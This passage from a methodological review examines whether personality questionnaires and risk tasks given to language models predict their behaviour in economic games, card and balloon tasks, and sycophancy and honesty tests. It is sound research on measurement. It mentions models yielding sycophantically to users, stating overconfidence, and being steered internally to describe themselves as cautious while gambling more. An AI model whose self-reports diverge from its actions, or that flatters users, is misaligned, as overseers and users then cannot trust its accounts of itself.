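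It is also doubtful that people's behaviour in games predicts much about their behaviour elsewhere. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez brought the same participants into a laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants reported how often they had done 20 kinds of helpful act, such as giving to charity. On the second, they played dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games, and the researchers paid them for one game chosen at random. On the third, as they left, each participant met one of several staged situations in which they could give money or help someone. Behaviour in the games did not significantly explain either the staged behaviour or the reported past behaviour.

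Each participant faced only one staged situation, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. The journal version, *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier work. The average correlation between games and field behaviour was .14, and about 40 per cent of the correlations were significant.

This limits what a successful validation against a game would prove. If a questionnaire correlates .25 with a game and the game correlates .14 with conduct elsewhere, the game accounts for a correlation of only .25 × .14, or about .04, between the questionnaire and that conduct. The questionnaire might still predict the conduct for other reasons, but researchers would have to test that directly.

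### Self-reports and observer reports in repeated games

Prompts can change how a model plays. *Assessing Behavioral Alignment of Personality-Driven Generative Agents in Social Dilemma Games* reported in 2024 that agents played differently in two games when their prompts specified different levels of the Big Five traits. Huang and Hadfi asked whether personality scores measured after such a prompt predict play. Their paper has not been peer reviewed.

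Huang and Hadfi gave each agent a personality by putting descriptive adjectives in its instructions, so the persona varies rather than the model. The agent then rated itself on 50 Big Five items. Other agents held conversations with it and rated it on the same items to produce the observer reports. Finally, the researchers paired the agents at random for ten rounds of each of five games. Before each move, an agent saw its opponent's move from the previous round.

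One game was the prisoner's dilemma. The other four were:

- pure coordination, in which both players get a point if they choose the same option
- the stag hunt, in which two players who hunt stag get 9 each, but one who hunts it alone gets nothing, while hunting hare always pays 7 or 8
- battle of the sexes, in which the players want to match but prefer different options
- Hawk–Dove, in which an aggressive player (a hawk) does well against a peaceful one (a dove), but two hawks get nothing

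Huang and Hadfi counted how often each agent cooperated, forgave (cooperated after the opponent had defected), reciprocated (copied the opponent's last move), took a risk, or switched from its own last move. They then used each trait to predict each count. Each prediction has an R², the share of the variance in behaviour that the trait accounts for. With one predictor, the square root of R² gives the size of the correlation but not its sign. The table converts the R² values that the paper discusses into correlation sizes.

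| Who rated the agent | Trait | Behaviour | R² | Size of correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Extraversion | Risk-taking | .074 | .27 |
| The agent itself | Conscientiousness | Reciprocity | .051 | .23 |
| The agent itself | Conscientiousness | Forgiveness | .049 | .22 |
| The agent itself | Extraversion | Cooperation | .048 | .22 |
| Observers | Agreeableness | Forgiveness | .097 | .31 |
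| Observers | Agreeableness | Cooperation | .087 | .29 |
| Observers | Neuroticism | Forgiveness | .072 | .27 |
| Observers | Neuroticism | Cooperation | .042 | .20 |

These correlations are about as large as the largest in the human meta-analysis. The pattern in the observer ratings is also plausible, since agreeableness predicts prosocial play in people. The link between self-rated extraversion and cooperation has no counterpart in the smaller human meta-analysis.

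However, it is hard to know how far to trust the figures, because Huang and Hadfi report no test on agents left out of the regression fits and don't say how many agents played or which model ran them. The number of agents matters because five traits and five behaviours give 25 correlations for each kind of report, and the paper discusses the larger ones. With 50 agents and no real relationships, the largest of 25 independent correlations would typically be about .31, which is also the largest value in the table. With 500 agents it would be about .10, so the results would be much more convincing.

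The same problem affects the paper's claim that self-reports and observer reports complement each other. Huang and Hadfi found that the two sets of scores together predicted the agents' rewards better than either set alone. But adding predictors to an ordinary regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it. With 100 agents and scores unrelated to the rewards, five trait scores would produce an average R² of about .05, and ten about .10. A test on new agents could show whether the second set of scores improves prediction.

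Random pairing adds more noise, because an agent's behaviour depends on its opponent. Suppose an agent cooperates in the first round of the prisoner's dilemma and then copies its opponent's last move. Over ten rounds, it cooperates ten times against a constant cooperator but only once against a constant defector, even though its disposition is the same. In pure coordination the two players always earn the same reward, so the reward measures the pair as much as either agent. Having every agent play the same scripted opponents would remove this source of variation.

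### When cooperation and risk are the same move

Huang and Hadfi define risk by regret, the difference between what a player got and the most it could have got against the same move by the opponent. They call one of the two actions risky if the largest regret it could bring is greater than the largest regret the other could bring.

In the stag hunt, an agent that hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0 instead of the 7 it would have got by hunting hare, so its regret is 7. An agent that hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 8 instead of 9, so its regret is 1. Hunting stag is therefore the risky action. The next table applies the definition to the payoffs printed in the paper.

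| Game | Action | Regret if the opponent cooperates, hunts stag or plays dove | Regret if the opponent defects, hunts hare or plays hawk | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stag hunt | Stag | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Stag hunt | Hare | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk–Dove | Dove | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hawk–Dove | Hawk | 0 | 1 | 1 |

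The paper counts cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and hunting stag as both risky and cooperative, so two of its five behaviours are the same by definition in these games. Forgiveness overlaps with both, since it means cooperating after a defection.

Cooperation is scored over three games (30 rounds) and risk-taking over four (40 rounds), with 20 rounds counting towards both. Suppose two agents differ only in those 20 rounds, where one always cooperates and the other never does. Both cooperate half the time in pure coordination and take the risky option half the time in the two remaining games. Their pooled cooperation rates are then 83 and 17 per cent, and their pooled risk-taking rates are 75 and 25 per cent. The first agent appears to take risks three times as often, even though the two differ only in cooperation. Extraversion's links to risk-taking and to cooperation may therefore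 be largely one finding.

The prisoner's dilemma also shows that maximum regret can be a poor measure of risk. In a single round, a player who cooperates gets exactly one point less than they would by defecting, whatever the opponent does, so cooperating is a certain sacrifice rather than a gamble.

In Hawk–Dove, Huang and Hadfi call hawk the risky action, but with their printed payoffs both actions have a maximum regret of 1, so neither is risky by their own definition. Hawk is riskier in the everyday sense, because it pays 3 or 0 while dove pays 2 or 1. Perhaps they classified it on that basis, or the printed payoffs differ from those in the experiment. Either way, a reader can't reproduce the risk score from the definition. In battle of the sexes, the definition makes it risky to choose the option the other player prefers (a maximum regret of 2, against 1 for one's own favourite), so the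 score counts both giving way in this game and aggression in Hawk–Dove as risk-taking.

A researcher who wants to distinguish risk-taking from cooperation should report each game's results separately. Measuring risk-taking in a task with no other player would be better still, because kindness couldn't affect the score.

### A selfish character in the ultimatum game

Another way to compare a disposition with play is to state the disposition in the prompt. In *When artificial minds negotiate*, Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) prompted 17 open models with descriptions of five levels of the dark factor of personality, a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense. The lowest level described the model as prioritising fairness and cooperation, and the highest described it as ruthlessly pursuing its own interests. The proposer divided €40 and could offer either €20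 or €8. The responder always received an offer of €8.

Models playing the proposer made the fair offer 91 per cent of the time when the prompt described the lowest level of the dark factor, and 17 per cent of the time at the highest. Among people whose dark factor had been measured by questionnaire, the figures were 90 and 34 per cent. The steeper fall in models isn't surprising, since instructing a model to be ruthless comes close to instructing it which offer to make.

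Responders changed much less, and not in a consistent direction. They accepted the €8 in 69 per cent of cases at the lowest level, 92 per cent at the middle level and 75 per cent at the highest. The explanations, however, changed steadily in both roles. The word "fairness" appeared in 89 per cent of justifications at the lowest level and 9 per cent at the highest. Someone who read only the explanations would have overestimated how much the prompt changed the responders' behaviour. Researchers should therefore score a choice separately from the model's reasons for it.

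The responder's choice is a poor criterion for selfishness. A selfish responder should accept, because €8 is better than nothing, but a forgiving one might accept too. A rejection could come from a sense of fairness or from spite. Ferraz and colleagues count acceptance as the prosocial choice, although it also earns the responder the most money. When they added the missing prediction to the prompt by spelling out what each trait level implied for the payoffs, the correlation between level and acceptance in five models went from −.29 to .46.

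Comparing the models with people doesn't resolve this, because Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human result. They write in the introduction that people high in the dark factor accept more unfair offers, but in the results section that these people reject more. They also report that models made fair offers much less often than people overall (49 against 81 per cent). But the model average weights all five levels equally, whereas the human average depends on how many people fall at each level, so the difference may reflect the design more than the models.

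### Beliefs about the trust game

A model can also predict what players will do. The prediction isn't quite a self-report, but researchers can check it against play in the same way. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, asked three models how the amount sent in a trust game would vary with attributes such as age, political views and openness. The models then played the game as 50 personas, each with $10.

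When the models had to predict dollar amounts, the median rank correlation between predicted and actual amounts was .83 for Gemma 2 27B, .50 for Llama 3.1 70B and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. A perfect correlation is sometimes easy to get by guessing. If an attribute has only two values, such as being a US citizen or not, the rank correlation can only be 1 or −1, and a guess is right half the time.

The models were worse at predicting how strongly an attribute would affect their own role-play than at predicting the direction of its effect. All three put the groups in the right order for openness, but they overestimated the share of variance in transfers that openness would explain by about 55 percentage points. In a separate test, the models predicted their own moves over several rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy. In most cases, their errors grew the further ahead they predicted.

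Mannekote and colleagues also showed the models their own stated beliefs before they played. The rank correlation rose from .40 to 1.00 and from .50 to .80 for the two Llama models, but fell from .40 to about zero for Gemma. As in Yang and colleagues' shared conversations, the models could match their play to their statements, so the higher correlations don't make the beliefs better predictors of ordinary play.

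### What is different when the player is a model?

#### Nothing to lose

Thielmann and colleagues describe prosocial behaviour as action that benefits others, often at some loss to oneself, but a model gives up nothing in these games. Researchers can only tell it to imagine being paid. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) found that this instruction made little difference to how consistently four models chose when dividing points between accounts or people. They did not measure generosity, and they only conjecture that the result extends to other behaviour.

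A game can show how a model divides resources, but not whether it would give up something of its own to help someone. When a model spends a user's money, the division may be what matters, although the user then pays for any generosity. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) found that a representative sample of people in the United Kingdom considered offers in the dictator game less appropriate when a language model made them for somebody than when a person did.

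#### Learned answers

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o gave away half of $100 in every one of 100 dictator games. As a responder in the ultimatum game, it was willing to accept $1 every time. These choices might reflect a generous character that is slow to take offence. But GPT-4o may simply have learned that an equal split is the usual social norm and that accepting any positive amount is the standard answer in game theory.

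Training on human feedback could strengthen such norms. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) asked several families of models six classic questions about preferences. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four, and the older Claude 2 to one. The researchers suggest that training on human feedback is part of the explanation. They did not test this, and their questions were not about fairness games, so the origin of GPT-4o's equal splits remains uncertain.

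Changing the payoffs would help separate a learned answer from a preference. If mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma earns 5 points instead of 3, and nothing else changes, cooperating becomes the best reply to a cooperator. A model that expects cooperation but still defects, reasoning that defection always scores higher, is probably repeating what it learned about the standard game. In a dictator game where the recipient already has $100, a player who cares about equal outcomes should give nothing, so a model that still gives half is following a rule about splitting.

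Learned norms can also leave too little variation to study. Wang and colleagues found that the standard deviation of repeated choices, as a share of the possible range, averaged .054 for GPT-4o and .030 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with .231 across people. Models can still be compared with each other, since the four in the study often differed, but repeated runs of one model can't stand in for a sample of people. Newer models have a related weakness when asked to simulate human players and survey respondents. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that general-purpose models tended to understate the diversity of human responses.

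#### Sensitivity to framing

Small changes to the prompt can also alter play. When Wang and colleagues replaced a free choice of number with a list of 21 options, the average decision changed significantly in 11 of the 20 combinations of model and role (55 per cent). Assigning a persona, such as an occupation or an age, changed it significantly in 35.7 per cent of cases. That share ranged from 12.5 per cent in the public goods game to 51.8 per cent for responders in the ultimatum game.

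These percentages show how often a change was statistically significant, not how large it was. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will show a significant change even if its average moves by only a dollar or two. Still, a researcher who uses only one format can't know whether the models would rank differently in another.

A model can still have a disposition if its behaviour changes with the framing. People also treat partners and rivals differently, and a stable difference of this kind can be part of someone's character. Suppose one model gives $50 when the prompt calls the other player a partner and $20 when it calls the other player a competitor, while a second model gives $35 in both cases. Their averages are identical, but only the first model responds to the relationship. If the $30 difference also appears with new wordings and in other games, it is reasonable to call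 it a disposition. A questionnaire should then be judged by whether it predicts that difference rather than the average gift.

This argument is much less persuasive for a change from typed numbers to a list of options, because that change has no obvious social meaning. The argument also requires better data, because a difference between two scores is usually less reliable than either score. If each framing has a reliability of .80 and the two correlate .60 across models, the reliability of the difference is only (.80 − .60)/(1 − .60) = .50. Researchers would need several wordings of each framing to measure the difference well.

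## What do risk-taking tasks measure in a language model?

Researchers have given language models two risk tasks from psychology, the Columbia Card Task and the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. Unlike economic games, these tasks involve no other player, which removes one source of contamination. But both have a best answer, so a model's score may reflect how well it calculates rather than its risk preference.

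### Cards and balloons

In the Columbia Card Task, the player has 32 face-down cards and knows how many are loss cards. Each gain card the player turns over adds a fixed number of points. A loss card subtracts many points and ends the round. The experimenter varies the number of loss cards and the sizes of the gain and loss from round to round, and counts how many cards the player turns over.

In the "hot" version, the player turns one card at a time and sees each result. In the "cold" version, the player says in advance how many cards to turn and gets no feedback. The cold version has the advantage that a loss card can't end the round before the experimenter learns how many cards the player meant to turn.

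In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, each pump of a balloon adds a little money to a temporary bank. The player can stop and collect the money at any time, but loses it if the balloon bursts first, which happens at an unknown point. The usual score is the average number of pumps on balloons that didn't burst, which understates how many pumps bold players intend to make. Suppose the burst is equally likely to come at any of 128 pumps, and a player aims for 32 pumps on half the balloons and 96 on the other half. Three quarters of the first group survive but only a quarter of the second, so the average over the survivors is 48, although the player aimed for an average of 64. In a later variant, the player chooses the number of pumps in advance, which avoids the problem.

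*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) turns the advance versions of both tasks into text prompts. The card prompt gives the number of loss cards, the gain and the loss, and the model answers with a number of cards from 0 to 32. The balloon prompt includes the reward per pump and the fact that the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

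A language model gives every possible next word a probability, so the researchers read off the probabilities of all the permitted numbers instead of waiting for the model to write an answer. The score is the logarithm of the odds that the number is more than half the maximum. A model that puts 20 per cent of the probability on numbers above 16 cards and 80 per cent on the rest scores log(.20/.80), or −1.39. At 40 per cent it would score −0.41.

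This score doesn't depend on chance, but it has two weaknesses. First, if a model's most likely answer rises from 4 cards to 12, the model has become much bolder, but its score changes only if numbers above 16 also become more likely. Second, the balloon score is based on answers that the models rarely give. The permitted answers, which are bare numbers, received about 4 per cent of the probability in the balloon task, compared with 98 per cent in the card task.

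### Where should a player stop?

Take a board with one loss card, a gain of 10 and a loss of 250. After k gain cards, 31 − k gain cards and the loss card remain. The next card is therefore worth, on average,

(10 × (31 − k) − 250) / (32 − k) = (60 − 10k) / (32 − k) points.

The first card is worth 1.9 points on average. If every earlier card was a gain card, the seventh is worth exactly zero on average and the eighth loses 0.4 points. Turning six or seven cards therefore gives the highest average score, 6.6 points. The best number of cards is the same in the hot and cold versions, because a player who is still in the round has seen only gain cards, and a player who plans in advance must assume the same when deciding whether to include each further card.

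The best number changes a great deal from board to board:

| Loss cards | Gain per card | Loss | Best number of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 250 | 6 or 7 |
| 1 | 30 | 750 | 6 or 7 |
| 1 | 30 | 250 | 23 |
| 3 | 30 | 250 | 4 or 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 250 | 0 |

The best number of cards to turn also depends on the exact rules. In Kocielnik and colleagues' description of the task, a loss card brings a penalty and ends the round. In one of the prompts they used to build their interventions, a loss card also wipes out everything the player has won in the round. On the first board, this rule lowers the best number to three or four, and a player who still turned seven cards would earn nothing on average.

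If the balloon is equally likely to burst at any of the 128 pumps, a player who plans n pumps keeps the money with probability (128 − n)/128. The average winnings are then n × (128 − n)/128 times the reward for one pump. They peak at 64 pumps, at 32 times that reward. Stopping at 50 still earns 30.5 times the reward on average, so a player who wants money has little reason to stop at exactly 64.

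A model told only that the balloon bursts at an unknown point can't work out that 64 pumps is best. If it assumes a maximum of 32 pumps, it should stop at 16. Its answer depends on the maximum it assumes, and perhaps on training data about the task, as well as on any preference for risk.

### Separating arithmetic from taste

If a model turns six cards and pumps 64 times, either it can maximise its average winnings or it remembers the published answers. In both cases, its choices are not evidence of a taste for risk. If it turns three cards instead, it may dislike risk or have miscalculated.

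Random answers can look like a disposition towards risk. A model that picked numbers at random would turn over 16 cards on average in the card task, more than twice the best number on the first board, and would seem reckless. In the balloon task it would average 64 pumps, which is the best number, and would seem to judge risk perfectly. Something similar may happen with people. In *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement*, Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig (2023) analysed two large datasets and found that numeracy and working memory were on average unrelated to risk-taking in behavioural tasks, but that the relationship varied widely between tasks. They attribute the variation to how each task presents its choices.

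The cleanest remedy is to offer choices between options with the same average reward. On the first board, planning n cards earns 5n(13 − n)/32 points on average, so 3 cards and 10 cards both earn 4.7. But 3 cards carry a 9 per cent chance of hitting the loss card, and 10 carry a 31 per cent chance. A model that keeps choosing the larger number in pairs like this is seeking risk, or at least not avoiding it. In the balloon task, plans of 40 and 88 pumps both earn 27.5 rewards on average, but the balloon survives 69 per cent of the time with 40 pumps and 31 per cent with 88.

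A researcher who wants to keep the ordinary task could add the average winnings for each number of cards to the prompt. If two models still behave differently, arithmetic doesn't explain it. The researcher could also ask each model, in a separate conversation, which number of cards maximises average winnings, to find out which models can do the calculation.

Researchers can also separate risk tolerance from learning statistically. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had agents choose among nine locations. The known reward rises from one location to the next, and so does the chance of losing points to a predator, which agents have to learn from experience. From each agent's choices, the researchers estimated its risk tolerance and learning speed separately. Without a persona, Llama 3.3 70B tolerated slightly less risk than people did (.65 against .74)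 and learned faster (.71 against .53). The average location chosen would have reflected both traits. However, the estimates are only as good as the assumed formula for how agents choose, whereas a choice between 3 cards and 10 can be interpreted without a formula.

### Do risk tasks agree in people?

A task free of arithmetic would still be a poor criterion if it measured willingness to take risks only in that task. Research on people gives good reason to worry about this. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking in a daylong session. The measures were 22 questionnaire scores, nine scores from eight behavioural tasks (including the card and balloon tasks), and eight scores for how often people did risky things such as smoking or gambling. The table shows the average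 correlations within and between the three groups.

| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | .06 | .13 |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | .03 |
| Reported activities | .13 | .03 | .18 |

The tasks agreed with each other barely more than they agreed with the questionnaires. When the researchers ranked people by their average position across the tasks, the result was close to what random rankings would have produced. By the same formula used for averaging several games, the average of nine task scores that correlate .08 has a reliability of only (9 × .08)/(1 + 8 × .08), or .44, as a measure of what they share. For 22 questionnaire scores that correlate .20, the reliability is .85.

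Psychologists interpret this pattern in different ways. Frey and colleagues conclude that people have a general risk preference, which questionnaires capture and which extends to activities such as smoking. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking*, a later study that uses their data, reports that this general factor was stable over six months, with a retest reliability of .85 in 109 participants. On this view, the tasks are at fault. Ralph Hertwig, one of Frey's co-authors, said of the tasks in a press release on idw, a German science news service, "It seems clear that they don't assess risk preference across situations."

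The questionnaires may agree because they share a method. Someone who sees themselves as daring will give daring answers to all of them, and the activity scores are self-reports too. Many of the 22 scores are also subscales of the same few questionnaires. The stability of the general factor doesn't rule out that it reflects self-image, since a self-image can be stable too.

Noise is a third explanation. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) pooled 358 risk measures from more than half a million people. They estimated an average reliability of .25 for behavioural tasks and .61 for questionnaires about attitudes to risk. Two tasks with a reliability of .25 would correlate only about .25 even if they measured the same thing. That is still three times the correlation Frey and colleagues found, so noise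 probably doesn't fully explain their result.

The measures also cover different parts of life. Bagaïni and colleagues sorted them into 14 domains and found behavioural tasks in only four, all to do with money. There is little reason to expect a gambling task to track someone's answers about white-water rafting. Pedroni, Frey and colleagues (2017) report in *The risk elicitation puzzle* that people's preference for risk changes considerably with the method of measuring it, which implies that even tasks about money give different results from one another.

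Under either reading, researchers need to test models on several risk tasks, and they first need to know whether models rank in the same order on each. A card task alone is not enough, because even good questionnaires for humans tend not to predict card choices, and if a questionnaire does predict a model's choices, its success may be peculiar to cards.

### Do models keep the same order across tasks?

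*Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six commercial models and 100 people, using three simulated jobs instead of cards or balloons. In the first, the player steers a drone past walls and through gusts of wind. In the second, the player monitors a patient's vital signs and assigns a level of urgency. In the third, the player divides money among three assets that differ in volatility.

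In each job, the player also rates the danger from 0 to 100, which helps separate misjudging a risk from accepting it. If two models both rate a market at 70, but one moves into the safest asset while the other stays in the most volatile one, they see the same danger but differ in their attitude to it. Sun and colleagues sorted every decision into five categories, from most cautious (1) to most aggressive (5), and fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the danger rating. The curve's average height is their measure of the model's risk attitude.

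The table ranks the models in each job, where 1 is the most cautious. The second column shows how often a model made its most common decision among cases it had rated as similarly dangerous, averaged over the three jobs.

| Model | Most common decision (%) | Drone | Triage | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.7 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 95.3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
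| Qwen3-Max | 96.3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Grok 4 | 80.3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Five of the six models rank in the same order in all three jobs. The sixth, Grok 4, is the most aggressive drone pilot but the most cautious model in the other two jobs. Sun and colleagues report a Kendall's W (a measure of agreement among rankings, from 0 to 1) of 1.00, but they leave Grok 4 out of the calculation. With all six models, W is .62, which is not statistically significant.

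The agreement among the five models is very unlikely to be luck, even though dropping the sixth, Grok 4, after seeing the results would usually be a bad sign. If the rankings were random, the chance that some five of the six models would rank in the same order in three tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. But someone choosing a model can't know in advance whether it will behave like those five or like Grok 4.

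The drone score may also partly measure navigation. It counts moves up or down as cautious corrections and moves towards the goal as aggressive, but the simulated wind pushes the drone horizontally, along its route, so moving up or down can't correct for it. Those moves may mostly serve to get round walls. In triage, choosing an urgency level means judging how much danger the patient is in, and some levels are clinically wrong, so a model could look more or less cautious just because it has better medical knowledge. Still, all six models come in the same order in triage and investment, which have little in common on the surface.

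Only the models' ranking by curve height was stable across the jobs. Their ranking changed for what Sun and colleagues call risk sensitivity, which is how steeply a model's decisions changed as its danger rating rose. A questionnaire about general caution therefore has a stable difference between these models to predict, but one about reacting to danger may not.

The comparison with people is weaker. Sun and colleagues found that the models cluster in a narrow band near the middle of the human range, and they suggest that safety training has averaged out the differences. But a sample of six typically spans only about half the range of a sample of 100 from the same bell curve. People also had at most 15 minutes for each task, so their scores are probably noisier than those of models with 100 trials, and noise widens a distribution. Okada and colleagues' result is easier to interpret on this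 point because they compared standard deviations, which were .19 for the risk tolerance of 100 copies of Llama 3.3 70B and .33 for people. But because those were copies of one model, the result doesn't show that different models resemble each other.

Sun and colleagues don't report whether their human participants kept the same order across the three jobs, so it's unclear whether models are more consistent than people or whether these jobs give more consistent results than the tasks Frey and colleagues used. They also didn't give the models a self-report questionnaire.

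### Changing the model from the inside

If questionnaire and risk-task scores correlate across models, that doesn't show that a shared disposition produces both. Developers might train their more capable models to describe themselves as careful, and those models might also calculate well enough not to turn too many cards. An intervention avoids this problem by changing only one thing inside a single model. If that changes both the questionnaire answers and the card choices, they have a common cause.

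Kocielnik and colleagues tried this on four open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters each. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers added a fixed list of numbers, called a steering direction, to the activations in the middle layers while the model answered a questionnaire or did a task. To build a direction, they usually averaged the activations under each of two contrasting conditions and subtracted one average from the other. They ran each test twice, once adding the direction and once subtracting it, and measured how far apart the scores were.

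The contrasts came from four sources:

- instructions to take or avoid risk in the task, such as "Flip as many cards as possible"
- the model's own choices, comparing boards on which it would turn many cards with boards on which it would turn few
- descriptions of people who seek or avoid risk
- Big Five profiles typical of risk-takers, which never mention risk

The questionnaires were a Big Five inventory, scored for the same profile, and a scale on which the respondent rates how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things. An effect counted only if it was far outside the range that random directions produced in the same model. The table shows how many combinations of method, model and test met that standard.

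| Source of the direction | Card and balloon choices | Questionnaire scores |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 24 of 32 |
| The model's own choices | 16 of 16 | Typical effect within the random range |
| Risk descriptions and Big Five profiles | 0 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taker made the models describe themselves as risk-takers but didn't change their choices. This fits the earlier result of Han and colleagues, whose persona prompts changed self-reports but not card choices. Directions built from the models' own choices changed what the models chose but not how they described themselves. Neither kind of direction changed both, even at higher intervention strengths.

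Task instructions seem to be the exception, but much of their effect on choices came from the wording. An instruction to flip as many cards as possible largely made the model name a bigger number. When the researchers removed the parts of the direction related to things like large quantities and answer format, only 32 per cent of the effect remained.

A plain prompt can still shift choices a lot. Okada and colleagues wrote personas that state an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. Their cautious, neutral and risky agents chose average locations of 3.1, 4.5 and 7.2 out of 9. However, stating an intention to seek risk is close to giving an instruction. The riskier agents also earned more points, so an agent that only pursued points would look risk-seeking in that task.

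Because choices and self-reports responded to different directions, Kocielnik and colleagues could push them the same way or opposite ways. When they pushed both towards risk or both towards caution, choices and self-reports moved together in 91 per cent of cases. When they pushed self-reports the opposite way from choices, the two moved in opposite directions in 77 per cent. Someone with access to a model's internals could therefore make it describe itself as more cautious while making it more willing to gamble.

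This is strong evidence that the questionnaire and the tasks don't depend on a single internal quantity in these four models, or at least not one that any of the nine methods found. It is weaker evidence about criterion validity. Self-reports could still rank different models correctly even if a direction changes only the self-report, because training might change a model's self-description and its choices together, by separate routes.

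The intervention also tests whether the two tasks measure the same thing, and here the evidence is less favourable. A direction built from a model's card choices had almost no effect on its balloon choices, and a direction built from balloon choices had almost no effect on cards. On average, only 7 per cent of the effect carried over. With one of the methods, adding rather than subtracting the card direction would raise a 20 per cent chance of turning more than half the deck to about 37 per cent, but would raise a 20 per cent chance of using more than half the pumps only to 22 per cent. These results needn't conflict with the steady rankings that Sun and colleagues found, since they compared different models and Kocielnik and colleagues changed one model at a time. But they don't support the idea that both tasks measure a single appetite for risk.

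The missing transfer may have a simpler explanation. The model mostly turns many cards on boards where doing so is the better choice. A direction built by contrasting these boards with the others may therefore represent the model's estimate of how good the board is, which is irrelevant to the balloon task. Researchers could remove this ambiguity by using choices of equal value. They could offer a model 3 cards or 10 in many different wordings, build a direction from the cases where it leans towards 10, and check whether adding that direction makes it prefer 88 pumps to 40.

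## Do scores predict behaviour better when the questions name the task?

Most personality questionnaires cover general habits, while a criterion task records one narrow kind of act. Someone who agrees that they worry a lot might still turn over many cards in a game with nothing at stake. A weak correlation may therefore mean only that the questionnaire and the task measure different things. If so, questions about the task itself should better predict behaviour on it.

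This explanation could apply to the weak and inconsistent links that Han and colleagues found between self-reports and behaviour. Of the significant links, 75 per cent of those for agreeableness ran in the same direction as in humans, but only 30 per cent of those for neuroticism did. The results also varied by model size. Agreeable people tend to conform more, and in the larger models self-reported agreeableness predicted more sycophancy, or giving way to a user's opinion. In the smaller models it predicted less sycophancy. Both results were significant.

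Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* by giving 11 models a Big Five questionnaire and questions about the tasks themselves. This study is separate from the steering experiments on risk-taking. It reuses the card task, along with Han and colleagues' tasks for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias.

### What the sycophancy, honesty and bias tasks measure

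In the sycophancy task, the model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma. It then gets the same dilemma along with a user's opinion, which always opposes its first answer. The score is the percentage of dilemmas on which the model switches to the user's side.

Some of these switches may have nothing to do with the user. If a model answers yes to a close dilemma 70 per cent of the time, two independent answers will differ in 42 per cent of cases (2 × .70 × .30). Repeating the dilemma without the user's opinion would show how many switches to expect by chance, but the task has no such condition. The task also doesn't measure flattery. And a model that changes its answer to an open moral question may be open-minded rather than sycophantic.

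In the honesty task, the model answers a general-knowledge question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. A second prompt shows it the answer and asks it to rate its confidence again. Han and colleagues calculate overconfidence, which is the average confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, and score how well the two ratings agree.

A model that gets 60 per cent of the answers right and always rates its confidence at 6 out of 10 shows no overconfidence, although its ratings are the same for right and wrong answers. Kocielnik and colleagues also use the Brier score, which corrects for this by averaging the squared difference between confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the result, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model that always gives a 6 scores .24, while one that gives 10 when right and 0 when wrong scores 0, the best possible score.

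Both of these measures partly reflect how much a model knows, because a model that answers every question correctly and always outputs 10 appears perfectly calibrated. The agreement score gives full marks to any model that always outputs 10, however often it is wrong, and none of the scores detects lying.

The bias task adapts the Implicit Association Test. In the human version, people sort words as quickly as they can, and faster sorting is supposed to reveal associations they might not admit to. In the untimed text version, the model gets a list of words such as "peace", "violence", "love" and "anger", and has to write "Black" or "White" after each one. Other lists cover gender, religion and health. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no preference and 1 means the choices follow the stereotype completely.

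These choices are hard to call implicit, since the model makes them openly and without a time limit. The instructions also forbid any other text, so the model can't add that the words have nothing to do with race. Stereotyped sorting may show only that the model recognises the stereotype the question seems to be about, not that it would treat people differently.

### Matching the question to the act

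The psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that a self-report predicts behaviour best when the two are equally specific, an idea known as the principle of compatibility. A single act has a target, an action, a context and a time, so a question meant to predict it should specify all four.

A broad trait predicts the average of many acts better than it predicts any single act. Suppose a trait correlates .20 with each of 20 acts, and the acts correlate .10 with one another. The trait then correlates about .53 with the average of all 20, because the influences specific to each act largely cancel out.

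Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour deals with single acts. It treats a person's intention as the most direct cause of what they do, and explains the intention by three other beliefs:

- attitude, or whether the act seems worthwhile
- subjective norm, or whether other people seem to expect it
- perceived behavioural control, or whether the person feels able to do it

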